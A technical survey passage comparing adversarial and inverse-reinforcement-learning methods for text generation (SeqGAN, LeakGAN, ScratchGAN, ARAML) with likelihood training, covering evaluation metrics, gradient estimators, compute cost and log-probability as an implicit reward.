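*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU to detect this. It computes each generated sentence's BLEU score against the other generated sentences, and a high average means that the sentences resemble one another. On image captions, counting sequences of up to four words, LeakGAN had a better BLEU score than likelihood training (0.355 against 0.305) but a worse Self-BLEU (0.848 against 0.583). SeqGAN was worse than likelihood training on both, at 0.294 and 0.670. Several of the *Texygen* researchers had worked on SeqGAN or LeakGAN, so they had no obvious reason to make GANs look bad.

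Two other measures use a separate language model, and lower is better on both. The language-model score measures how improbable the generated text is to a model trained on real text. Like the oracle score, it reflects only quality. The reverse language-model score measures how improbable real text is to a new model trained on the generated text. If the generator never writes about sport, the new model learns nothing about sport and does badly on real sentences about it. Ungrammatical output also makes the new model worse, so this score reflects both quality and variety.

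Semeniuta and colleagues tested several measures by damaging real text. When they removed whole topics from a sample, the reverse language-model score and the Fréchet distance detected the loss, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not. The Fréchet distance converts sentences to vectors with a pretrained network and compares the mean and spread of the real and generated vectors. BLEU also changed little when the researchers deleted words at random. None of these measures would detect that a model had memorised its training data.

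Evaluation has remained difficult. *SOL* (2026) objects to a common practice in recent work of reporting perplexity together with the entropy of the tokens within each generated text. Neither number measures how the generated texts compare with the real data.

### Tuning and lucky runs

Semeniuta and colleagues also criticised earlier papers for reporting only their best run. GAN results vary a lot with the random starting point, so the best run overstates how well a method usually performs. For a fairer comparison, they gave almost all the methods the same small recurrent generator and trained them on 600,000 short sentences. They ran 100 trials per method to find good settings, then retrained the best version seven times and reported the average.

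| | Likelihood training | SeqGAN, one reward per sentence | SeqGAN, a reward at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model score (lower is better) | 28.7 | 27.1 | 37.5 |
| Reverse language-model score (lower is better) | 80.3 | 94.6 | 80.7 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 0.273 | 0.316 | 0.364 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 3.27 |

The simplest SeqGAN produced slightly better but less varied sentences than likelihood training, and its lead in human ratings was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Semeniuta and colleagues concluded that no GAN was convincingly better than likelihood training, though the simplest SeqGAN was not convincingly worse. GANs that produced continuous outputs, as image generators do, were much worse. One scored 0.197 on BLEU, close to likelihood training's 0.204, but raters gave its sentences 1.4 out of 5.

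### The temperature sweep

One model often scores higher on quality while another scores higher on variety, so it is unclear which is better overall. A GAN may also do only what a likelihood-trained model does at a lower temperature. Caccia and colleagues (2018, revised 2020) addressed both problems by testing each model at many temperatures.

The temperature α divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/α and rescaling. At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16, and close to zero the model almost always picks the likelier word. Caccia and colleagues show the effect on a model trained on news. At 2.0 its sentences are ungrammatical, at 0.7 they are good and still varied, and at 0 it repeats one sentence about a company's share price.

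Each temperature gives one point on a graph of quality against variety, and the points form a curve. If one model's curve is better everywhere, that model writes better sentences at every level of variety.

In a footnote, the researchers reported that most of the official code for earlier GANs was "prone to extreme mode collapse", which made published results hard to reproduce. They didn't say which programs failed or how often. Tuning every published GAN would have taken too many resources, so they built one system, RL-GAN, with optional improvements from several earlier papers, including likelihood pretraining, LeakGAN's shared features, a score for every token and an entropy bonus. They ran 300 trials to find the best combination. The likelihood model used the same code with adversarial training turned off and got 50 trials. RL-GAN may have needed more trials because it had more settings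 to tune. It did better than the official versions of SeqGAN and LeakGAN.

William Fedus, who had led the work on MaskGAN, was one of the researchers, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

### Results on artificial data

The oracle score was the easiest to beat. Caccia and colleagues took the GAN and IRL scores below from the original papers. For their own likelihood model, they only lowered the temperature. The score for the oracle's own sequences comes from Shi and colleagues.

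| | Oracle score, 20 tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL (Shi and colleagues) | 6.91 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |
| The oracle's own sequences | 5.75 |

At a temperature of 1, this likelihood model scored worse than the one in the SeqGAN paper, which scored 9.04, so a stronger baseline does not explain the result. At a temperature of 0.4, it scored better than every published system and also better than the real data. No model can imitate the oracle better than the oracle itself, so these scores are better evidence that the measure is flawed than that one method is better than another.

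The fairer test also measured variety, using the probability that each model assigned to held-out sequences from the oracle. Likelihood training beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and RL-GAN at every level of variety. Only cooperative training matched it, but that method does not use reinforcement learning and was much more complicated than likelihood training.

### Results on news

The main test on real text used the EMNLP 2017 News dataset. For most of the GANs, Caccia and colleagues used scores from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), which members of the SeqGAN and LeakGAN teams wrote. The comparison on news therefore didn't depend on getting anyone else's code to work.

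At a temperature of 0.8, likelihood training had a BLEU score of 0.32 for sequences of up to five words and a Self-BLEU of 0.41. LeakGAN was worse on both, with scores of 0.27 and 0.51. SeqGAN produced more varied text than either, with a Self-BLEU of 0.27, but its BLEU was only 0.09. Across the whole temperature sweep, likelihood training had a better trade-off between quality and variety than all of the GANs. It also did better than FM-GAN, an adversarial method without reinforcement learning, which the researchers tested using the best model its creators could provide. Replacing BLEU and Self-BLEU with the two language-model scores gave the same result.

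Temperature is an imperfect control because it acts on one word at a time, so it removes too much variety from the beginnings of sentences. Caccia and colleagues tried two alternatives, beam search and discarding sentences to which the generator assigned low probability. These gave somewhat better results but were slower or harder to adjust. Likelihood training still beat RL-GAN when these methods replaced temperature.

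### What adversarial training did to the generator

RL-GAN's entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, and the model assigned much lower probability to held-out text. Lower entropy tends to produce cleaner sentences, so this looks like progress if only quality is measured. Caccia and colleagues left open whether adversarial training also taught the generator anything new.

The best versions of RL-GAN had long likelihood pretraining and the smallest learning rate, so adversarial training barely changed them. Semeniuta and colleagues had already found that their best GANs by Fréchet distance used the lowest learning rate in their search, which they described as equivalent to no adversarial training.

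*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage more directly by testing how well SeqGAN predicted the next character in Wikipedia text. SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training, where lower is better. The best language models of the time scored 1.19. The test favours likelihood training, which optimises this quantity. It also supplies real prefixes, so it can't show whether a GAN handles its own mistakes better.

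Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias mattered less than the difficulties of training a GAN on text. They argued that if exposure bias were the main problem, likelihood training should have been weakest on long text, but it still beat the GANs there. However, their "long" text consisted of single news sentences, so the result is weak evidence about whole articles.

### An independent check

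*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) reports a separate sweep and also looks for single metrics that measure quality and variety together. One, MS-Jaccard, compares how often each short word sequence occurs in generated and real text. The score falls when the generator uses a sequence too often or too rarely.

On captions, comparing sequences of up to four words, RankGAN scored higher than likelihood training on BLEU (0.569 versus 0.507) but lower on MS-Jaccard (0.224 versus 0.322). A fresh sample of real captions scored 0.430 on MS-Jaccard. With artificial data, the oracle's probabilities are known, which makes it possible to estimate a symmetric distance between each model and the oracle.

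| | Oracle score per sequence (lower is better) | Symmetric distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 167.0 | 7.1 |
| SeqGAN | 163.2 | 10.1 |
| MaliGAN | 168.1 | 8.5 |
| RankGAN | 166.8 | 12.1 |

SeqGAN beats likelihood training on the measure introduced with it, but does worse when variety is also measured. The sweeps ranked the methods in the same order as the joint measures in almost every case.

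This study tuned its models less carefully. It used Texygen's default settings, and on real text it stopped training each GAN when BLEU was highest. Stopping there probably favoured versions with little variety, which would then do badly on the joint measures. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap to likelihood training in its own sweep, with text that was slightly more consistent overall but less consistent locally.

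### Problems with the critics' own measures

BLEU and Self-BLEU are unreliable as a pair for comparing text generators. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2020) describes a fake generator that copied sentences from the reference set and sometimes produced a string of random words. The copies got perfect BLEU scores, and the random words counted as variety. On news, with sequences of up to four words, the fake generator's BLEU was 0.211 higher than that of real text with the same Self-BLEU. Likelihood training led LeakGAN by only 0.07 on that measure, so the BLEU curves are weak evidence by themselves.

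The other evidence is more reliable. Li and colleagues proved that, for some pairs of measures, no model can beat the real distribution on both. Montahaei and colleagues had used one such pair, the oracle score and the model's entropy, in their sweep on artificial data, and likelihood training did better there too. The reverse language-model score would also penalize a generator for producing random words, because the new model would be trained on them.

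There is therefore strong evidence that the published GANs did not beat likelihood training for small recurrent networks that generate single sentences without any input. This evidence does not show whether the same is true for other tasks or networks.

### Conditional tasks and pretrained networks

All of these comparisons used unconditional generation, where the model receives no input and should reproduce the whole range of its training data. In translation or summarisation, users mostly want one good answer to each input, so a loss of variety matters less and the main objection to the early results is weaker. Semeniuta and colleagues left captioning and translation to future work, and Caccia and colleagues limited their conclusion to unconditional generation. The sweeps also left out MaskGAN, which fills gaps in existing text.

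Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, acknowledged that earlier language GANs had done worse than likelihood training. They initialised both the generator and the discriminator from a 60-million-parameter version of T5, a pretrained network. By sampling at lower temperatures during training, they improved on likelihood training in question generation, summarisation and unconditional text generation. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021) also reports beating likelihood training on the first two tasks.

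Adversarial training was still not easy on conditional tasks. In *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022), a plain GAN scored 9.4 BLEU on question generation, and the same GAN with a training scheduler scored 16.2.

### The learned reward

The critics compared generators, but inverse reinforcement learning is also supposed to produce a useful reward. Caccia and colleagues came closest to testing such a reward when they trained a discriminator against a fixed generator and used it to discard the least convincing sentences. This hardly changed the balance of quality and variety, even with the best discriminator from 100 trials.

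Scialom and colleagues found one reason a discriminator is an unreliable reward. They trained one on machine-written summaries sampled at a temperature of 1. It gave summaries sampled the same way an average probability of 0.23 of being human, and human summaries 0.79. When the same generator always chose the most likely next word, its summaries averaged 0.76. The discriminator had learned to detect one style of machine output but scored another almost as highly as human writing. A generator trained on this reward can therefore raise its score by changing style without writing any better.

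Neither experiment used a reward learned by IRL. Caccia and colleagues included the IRL method of Shi and colleagues only in their list of oracle scores, and nobody ran a temperature sweep on it. Its results on captions are also harder to explain by temperature alone, because it beat likelihood training on backward BLEU, which depends on variety, as well as on forward BLEU. A better-tuned likelihood model at a slightly lower temperature might have matched it, since cleaner sentences also improve backward BLEU. Caccia and colleagues could have tested this with their code and tuned baseline.

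## How much did discrete tokens, instability and cost matter?

Researchers gave three reasons why adversarial training did worse on text than on images: text consists of discrete tokens, training is unstable, and sampling completions takes a lot of compute. All three were obstacles for *SeqGAN* in 2016. By 2019 researchers had workable solutions to each, but the resulting generators still did not clearly beat likelihood training.

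### Pixels and tokens

An image generator computes each pixel as a smooth function of its parameters. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50, and the discriminator's output D rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness. Brightening the pixel to 0.51 then raises D by 0.002. The chain rule multiplies the slope of 0.2 by the slope of the brightness with respect to each generator parameter, which gives the direction to move each parameter to raise D.

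A text generator also computes its probabilities smoothly, but then a program draws a word at random. Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.50. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "blue" if the number is below 0.50. If the number is 0.30, the program writes "blue", and it would still write "blue" if training raised the probability to 0.51. A tiny change in the parameters doesn't change the word, so the word's slope is zero. The chain rule multiplies the discriminator's slope by this zero, so the generator learns nothing.

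The average reward, however, changes smoothly with the policy's probabilities. In the earlier example, the best discriminator's D is 0.583 for "blue" and 0.375 for "grey". If the policy writes "blue" with probability p, its average score is 0.583p + 0.375(1 − p), which rises steadily with p. So a useful gradient exists for text too, and the difficulty is estimating it.

### REINFORCE and its noise

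The policy gradient in *SeqGAN* uses an estimator called REINFORCE, also known as the score-function gradient. It rests on the identity

∇ (average of R) = average of (R · ∇ log π),

which holds because ∇π equals π · ∇ log π. The right-hand side needs only the discriminator's score R for each sample, so it no longer matters that the discriminator's slope can't get through. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average. It is also very noisy.

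The two-word example shows how noisy the gradient estimate is. If a single parameter θ sets p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and p starts at 0.5, then ∇ log π is 0.5 when the policy samples "blue" and −0.5 when it samples "grey". Multiplying each value by its word's score gives estimates of 0.292 and −0.188. The true gradient is 0.052, so half the samples push θ the wrong way. The standard deviation of the estimate is 4.6 times the gradient, and averaging about 21 samples reduces it to the size of the gradient.

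A standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average recent reward, from every score. This adds no bias, because ∇ log π averages to zero. Here the average score is 0.479, and after subtracting it both words give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.052. The noise disappears only because the example has two equally likely words. With thousands of possible words, and rewards that also depend on later words, a baseline removes only part of the noise.

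Likelihood training avoids this noise altogether. It never samples from the model, so it can compute the exact gradient for any given text.

### Continuous relaxations

The other way around the problem is to replace the sampled word with something continuous, so that the discriminator's gradient can reach the model's parameters. The best-known method is Gumbel-softmax. Adding Gumbel noise to each word's log-probability and picking the word with the highest result is equivalent to an ordinary random draw. Gumbel-softmax replaces that pick with a smooth function, so the output might be a blend of 90 percent "blue" and 10 percent "grey". A small change in the parameters then changes the blend slightly.

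*Training language GANs from Scratch* explains that such relaxations have lower variance than REINFORCE but are biased. The bias arises because they give the gradient for blends of words, while the finished generator has to write actual words. Making the blends closer to single words reduces the bias but increases the variance.

In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) gave the discriminator the generator's whole list of probabilities at each position. For a real sentence, the list had a 1 for the actual word and 0 for every other word. The discriminator could therefore spot a fake by any value in between, however good the sentence was. In an ordinary GAN, the gradient fades once the discriminator has learned such a cue. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore preferred a Wasserstein GAN, which penalises the discriminator for scores that change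 too steeply. Even when this discriminator separates real from fake perfectly, its gradient stays useful. Their recurrent generators also had to start with five-word sentences and work up to longer ones.

Press, Bar and colleagues (2017), in *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, worked with characters instead of words. At each step, their generator received an average of all the characters, weighted by the probabilities it had just computed. When trained on strings of 32 characters, it produced mostly repeated punctuation. Results improved when they started with short strings, mixed lengths, and supplied real text for everything but the last character. Together, these three changes raised the share of output words that also occurred in a held-out test set from 28.8 to 87.7 percent, but only 3.8 percent of the four-word sequences occurred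 there. A typical sample read "Researchers have played people a".

Press and colleagues acknowledged that supplying real text could bring back exposure bias, which they had used a GAN partly to avoid. Semeniuta and colleagues found that generators with continuous outputs did much worse than those trained with REINFORCE. Most later work on text accepted REINFORCE's noise and looked for ways to reduce it.

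### Rewards that are flat or keep moving

Reducing the noise does not help much if the reward carries little information. In one *SeqGAN* experiment, the generator got only 20 passes of likelihood pretraining, far too few to converge. Adversarial training then improved it slowly and erratically, because the discriminator gave almost everything the generator wrote the same low reward.

Even an informative reward changes as the policy learns. In the two-word example, retraining the discriminator turned the reward for "blue" from positive to negative. The policy and the discriminator can converge together when their updates are small and exact, but noisy updates to both make that much harder.

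Researchers usually responded by tuning how often each network trains, but no schedule worked in every case. Shi and colleagues needed ten reward updates for each generator update, while Press and colleagues did best with 50 generator updates for every ten discriminator updates. *Training language GANs from Scratch* used one of each and reports that five discriminator updates per generator update failed. Anyone trying adversarial training on a new task therefore had to search for a schedule again.

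### ScratchGAN

The same paper, by Cyprien de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind, gives the clearest evidence that the instability could be fixed. Their system, ScratchGAN, uses ready-made word vectors but no likelihood pretraining. It learns with REINFORCE and a baseline, and is stable mainly because of three well-known techniques.

- **Dense rewards.** A recurrent discriminator reads the sentence from left to right and scores it after every token. The reward for a token is 2D − 1, which always lies between −1 and 1. A sentence that starts well and then falls apart still earns something for its beginning.
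- **Large batches.** Each update averages over 512 sentences on news and 768 on Wikipedia text, which reduces the noise in the gradient.
- **Discriminator regularisation.** Dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation make it harder for the discriminator to memorise the real sentences. A discriminator that has memorised them can reject any new sentence, however good.

To see what mattered, the researchers started from a version of SeqGAN that already had a reward for every token, without pretraining, and added the other elements one by one. On news, the Fréchet distance fell from 0.084 to 0.015. Larger batches helped most, and regularisation also helped substantially. None of the 50 training runs they then did from random starting points diverged or collapsed. A run took one to five days on a single graphics processor.

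How close ScratchGAN came to likelihood training depends on the measure. Its Fréchet distance was slightly better on both datasets, but that comparison favours ScratchGAN because the researchers used Fréchet distance to pick its best version and perplexity to pick the likelihood model. On news, ScratchGAN's perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for likelihood training and 5,725 for random output, though perplexity favours likelihood training. The language-model scores also suggested that likelihood training produced more varied text.

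ScratchGAN's discount factor casts doubt on a common argument for reinforcement learning, that it lets a model plan whole sentences. The best value on news was 0.23, so a reward two tokens later counted for about 5 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward three tokens later for about 1 percent. The generator was learning almost entirely from the immediate score of each token. It was still trained on prefixes it had written itself, which likelihood training doesn't do. On Wikipedia text the best value was 0.79, but training went well over a wide range of values.

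The discriminator also overfitted quickly on small datasets such as the Penn Treebank. SeqGAN's training sets were even smaller, so too little data may have caused some of the instability in early experiments.

### ARAML

*ARAML* (2019) attributes the instability to policy gradients and avoids them. It takes a real sentence and replaces a few words, using a language model to choose plausible substitutes. The discriminator scores the edited sentence, and the generator then trains on it with ordinary maximum likelihood, giving more weight to sentences that score well. Because the samples stay close to real text, the generator never has to learn from batches of very poor ones.

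The table shows results on image captions, with standard deviations. Forward and reverse perplexity are versions of the two language-model scores described earlier. Forward perplexity reflects only quality, while reverse perplexity also reflects variety.

| | Forward perplexity (lower is better) | Reverse perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 18.8 ± 0.5 | 38.8 ± 1.0 |
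| SeqGAN | 33.1 ± 2.0 | 49.2 ± 2.4 |
| LeakGAN | 11.4 ± 2.7 | 87.5 ± 6.4 |
| IRL (Shi and colleagues) | 41.9 ± 11.8 | 84.2 ± 7.0 |
| ARAML | 27.0 ± 0.6 | 35.8 ± 0.5 |

ARAML was much steadier than the other adversarial methods. Compared with likelihood training, it covered the range of real captions somewhat better, but its output was less fluent. Its output was also less fluent on news, and its advantage in reverse perplexity (188 versus 192, where lower is better) was smaller than the variation between runs. It did better in dialogue, where judges preferred the grammar of its replies 56.5 percent of the time and that of a likelihood-trained model's replies 36.5 percent of the time.

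ARAML stabilizes adversarial training by training the generator on lightly edited human sentences instead of its own output. As a result, the generator gets little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, which adversarial training was partly meant to provide.

The table also weakens the case for the IRL method of Shi and colleagues, who had reported that it produced more varied captions than likelihood training. Here it did worse than likelihood training on both measures, and its reverse perplexity on news was about six times as high, at 1,125. *ARAML* ran the original code with its original settings and noted that the older methods were sensitive to those settings. Better tuning might have helped, but this attempt by another team did not reproduce the published advantage.

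### What the completions cost

Suppose SeqGAN samples 16 completions after each token. In a 20-token sentence, 19 tokens remain after the first, 18 after the second, and so on, for a total of 190. Sixteen completions at each position therefore take 16 × 190 = 3,040 extra tokens. For N completions and a text of T tokens, the number is

N × T(T − 1)/2,

so doubling the length roughly quadruples the cost.

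| | 20-token sentence | 1,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tokens for 16 completions per position | 3,040 | 7,992,000 |
| Texts for the discriminator to score | 305 | 15,985 |
| Tokens in 16 separate, complete outputs | 320 | 16,000 |

Likelihood training generates no tokens because it uses existing text. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes every position in that text in one parallel pass. SeqGAN's method had to generate 8 million tokens for a page or two of training text, which made it infeasible for long documents.

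Adversarial training never required sampled completions, though. ScratchGAN computes all its rewards in one pass over the sentence, so the computation grows only linearly with sentence length. ARAML also needs no completions, because it gives each edited sentence a single score.

Later reinforcement learning on language models usually scores only the finished output too. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several complete answers to the same prompt. Each answer's reward is its score compared with the group's average, and every token in the answer shares that reward. Sixteen answers of 1,000 tokens each require generating 16,000 tokens, about a five-hundredth of what the completions would need. But a good sentence in a bad answer gets a low reward, and only averaging over many answers corrects this.

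Generating 16,000 tokens one after another still costs far more than processing them in a single parallel pass. This is a strong reason not to use adversarial training for pretraining, which covers enormous amounts of text. The reason is weak after pretraining, because developers now accept the same cost for other kinds of reinforcement learning.

### Policy gradients on language models today

Policy gradients on sampled tokens are now routine. RLHF commonly uses them to raise the score from a reward model, and training with verifiable rewards uses them to raise the share of correct answers in mathematics and programming. These tokens are as discrete as SeqGAN's, and the gradient estimators are derived from REINFORCE. Discreteness alone therefore can't explain why adversarial imitation remained unusual.

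These methods have two advantages that SeqGAN lacked. They start from a large pretrained model, whose outputs are usually good enough that some score clearly better than others. Their reward also normally stays fixed while the policy learns, or changes only occasionally, whereas an adversarial reward has to keep changing. Of the three technical causes, instability is therefore the one that still distinguishes adversarial imitation from the reinforcement learning that developers adopted.

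### Adversarial imitation in animation and robotics

Researchers used adversarial imitation to control simulated bodies despite its instability. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) used GAIL to teach a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joint movements to walk. Their demonstrations were recordings of people walking that totaled less than 30 seconds.

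Merel and colleagues' first attempt produced jerky movements. The recordings were noisy, and some of the motions were physically impossible for the simulated body, so exact joint angles were a poor basis for comparison. The team then restricted the discriminator to a few measurements, such as the body's velocity and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. The walking improved dramatically. This approach required knowing which measurements mattered, and the equivalent measurements for prose are less obvious.

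*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical animation tool called adversarial motion priors. Half of the character's reward comes from a simple task, such as reaching a target or dribbling a ball, and half comes from a discriminator that compares its movements with a collection of motion clips. The animator thus uses a formula to specify the task and examples to specify how the character should move. The method worked on a humanoid, a dog and a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and combined movements from different unlabelled clips.

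Peng and colleagues also called adversarial reinforcement learning "highly unstable" and took several precautions. They trained the discriminator to output 1 for real motion and −1 for generated motion, which gives a more useful gradient than the usual loss, and converted its output into a reward between 0 and 1. They found it crucial to penalise steep changes in its output around real data. They also trained it on both older and recent generated motions to keep it from overfitting to the latest ones. Training took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

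In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues called adversarial imitation "a popular framework" for continuous control. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks to compare over 50 design choices. The discriminator needed little or no regularisation on the four easiest tasks. It did need regularisation on harder tasks, where dropout and weight decay often worked about as well as techniques designed for GANs. This agrees with ScratchGAN's results on text.

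Some of their other findings are less encouraging for language, where the demonstrations are text written by people. Most research on control uses demonstrations from another trained program, but two of the tasks also had human demonstrations. With these, the discriminator overfitted more easily and needed more regularisation. AIRL's reward worked best with artificial demonstrations, while GAIL's worked best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this is because GAIL's measure of mismatch has an upper limit, which helps when the learner can't match a person exactly. These results come from only two tasks, so they are limited evidence.

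They also tested AIRL's changes to the discriminator. Including the policy's own probability made performance significantly worse, mainly with a reinforcement-learning algorithm that reuses old data. The separate shaping term made little difference. Fu and colleagues had introduced these changes to recover a portable reward, but this study did not measure portability.

Not all researchers in control favored adversarial methods. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms in the same setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial ones. In 2025, Chirra and colleagues still described adversarial imitation as "often considered unstable" and were looking for more stable reward rules.

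Animators had a reason to put up with this that language researchers lacked. Motion capture records how a body moves, but not the forces its muscles apply. Behavioural cloning requires the demonstrator's actions, so it can't learn directly from such recordings, whereas a discriminator can compare one movement with another. The main alternative was to make the character track a particular clip, which required a hand-made measure of similarity and often a separate program to choose the clip. In text, the writer's actions are the words themselves, so likelihood training can use all of them directly.

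## Does likelihood training already solve the same problem?

Adversarial training lets an image generator learn without computing the probability of a given picture, which is hard to compute. Language models, however, compute the probability of any text exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) therefore argue in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* that an adversary is an indirect way for a language model to reach what likelihood training reaches directly. Other results go further and imply that a model trained by likelihood has already solved the IRL problem. These arguments depend on assumptions, some of which fail in practice.

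### Log-probability as a reward

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that p(text) = exp(R(text))/Z and looks for the reward R that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose that R can be any function at all, and that a language model π fits the demonstrations as well as any distribution can. Now let the reward for each token be

r(s, a) = log π(a|s).

1. Summed over a text, these rewards give R(text) = log π(text), because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities.
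2. So exp(R(text)) = π(text), and Z, the sum over all texts, is 1.
3. The distribution exp(R)/Z is therefore π itself. No other reward can make the demonstrations more probable, since it would define a distribution that fits them better than π.

The log-probability thus solves the IRL problem, with no need to estimate Z or train a second network. The first step works because transitions in text are deterministic.

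AIRL reaches the same answer by a longer route, since its learned function f ideally ends up as these same log-probabilities.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive the result token by token. They start from a form of IRL that needs only a fixed set of demonstrations and learns Q(s, a), the value of a token including the rewards that come after it. In its simplest form, the quantity to maximise at each position is

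Q(s, a) − log Σ exp Q(s, a'), where the sum runs over every token a' in the vocabulary.

A language model's raw scores, called logits, become log-probabilities by exactly this formula. Likelihood training therefore maximises the IRL objective, with the logits as Q. If V(s) stands for the log Σ exp term, the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s').

Li and colleagues call this the endogenous reward. The V terms work like AIRL's shaping term h. When the rewards are summed over a text, these terms cancel, leaving the text's log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

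However, likelihood training does not fully determine the reward for a single token. Adding 5 to every logit at one prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises V there by 5, which moves 5 units of reward from the last token of the prefix to the token that follows it.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists another assumption, that the demonstrations are close to optimal. Internet text hardly meets it. A model trained on such text gives a common mistake a higher reward than a rare insight, because the log-probability measures how often people write something rather than how much they want it.

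### Using the log-probability to judge and to train

Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward as a judge on RM-Bench, a set of paired answers in which one is better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the answer with the higher total reward was the better one 70.2 percent of the time. The best alternative that needed no extra training scored 64.6 percent with the same model, and the best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1. The method scored 84.7 percent on chat but was not far above chance on mathematics (56.7) and code (53.2). Qwen's developers had already trained this model on preferences as well as on next tokens, so we can't tell from this test how much of the method's accuracy came from likelihood training alone.

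In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, which they kept fixed. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

A model can improve by learning from a reward it already contains only if the training objective omits the full entropy bonus of maximum-entropy IRL. With that bonus, the best policy for the reward log π is π itself. Li and colleagues' theory leaves the bonus out, so the best policy always produces the single most probable text. The training therefore resembles lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole texts instead of one token at a time. That can help in mathematics, where one correct answer is enough. In theory, repeating the procedure brings no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that would be extracted from it.

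They also prove a bound on the trained policy's shortfall that grows with the length of the text, while their bound for the original model grows with the square of the length. Both are upper limits, so the comparison does not prove that the original model is worse. They warn that a model trained this way may reward itself for statements that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning and measures each token's reward relative to a baseline before using it in reinforcement learning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards computed from a model's probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a dedicated scoring layer, especially on unfamiliar data, even when both are trained on the same data with the same loss.

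### A discriminator made of two policies

Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, came to a related conclusion from within adversarial imitation. AIRL's discriminator compares exp(f), which can be any positive number, with the policy's probability. Barde and colleagues replaced exp(f) with the probability under a second policy, π̃:

D = π̃(text) / (π̃(text) + π(text)).

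The discriminator is at its best when π̃ matches the demonstrator, and π̃ is then also the policy the generator should adopt. So the algorithm from Barde and colleagues trains the discriminator for a while, copies π̃ into π, generates new samples and repeats, with no reinforcement-learning step. It did better than widely used imitation methods on a range of control tasks, but they did not try it on text.

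For text, the method comes very close to likelihood training. Just after each copy, π̃ and π are identical and D is 1/2 for every text. The first update then moves π̃ in the direction

½ × (average of ∇ log π̃ over demonstrations) − ½ × (average of ∇ log π̃ over the policy's own texts).

The second average is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline adds no bias to REINFORCE, so half of an ordinary likelihood step remains. Until π̃ moves away from π, the policy's own texts contribute only noise.

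*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a variant of SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method that trains a language model to prefer demonstrations to its own output. On average, the variant makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning.

### Turning a discriminator into a better language model

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues connect the two kinds of training without assuming a perfect fit. Let q be the current language model, and let f be a discriminator that gives each text a score between 0 and 1, high if the text looks machine-made. Its advantage, a, is its average score on the model's texts minus its average score on the training data. If a is above zero, there is a better model:

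q'(text) = q(text) · exp(−a · f(text)) / Z.

This makes suspicious texts less probable and lowers the average loss per training text by at least a²/2. The loss changes by a times the average of f over real texts, plus log Z. Log Z is at most −a times the average of f over the model's texts, plus a²/2. The two terms containing averages sum to −a², so the total change is at most −a²/2.

In the two-word example, the model writes "grey" half the time and the demonstrator writes it 30 percent of the time. A discriminator that flags every "grey" has an advantage of 0.2. The formula lowers the model's probability of "grey" from 0.5 to 0.45, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.658, a drop of 0.035, which is more than the guaranteed 0.02. Further rounds bring the probability towards 0.3, where the discriminator's advantage disappears.

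Conversely, if another model has a lower loss than q on the training data, comparing the two models' probabilities gives a discriminator that can tell q's output from the data. So if no discriminator can tell a model's output from the data, likelihood training can't improve that model, provided the discriminators and the models are about equally powerful.

That proviso matters because q' has to be a model the developer can use. A network with a softmax output, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, can include f as one more feature, but this makes the network larger. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that a developer might as well train a larger model by likelihood from the start.

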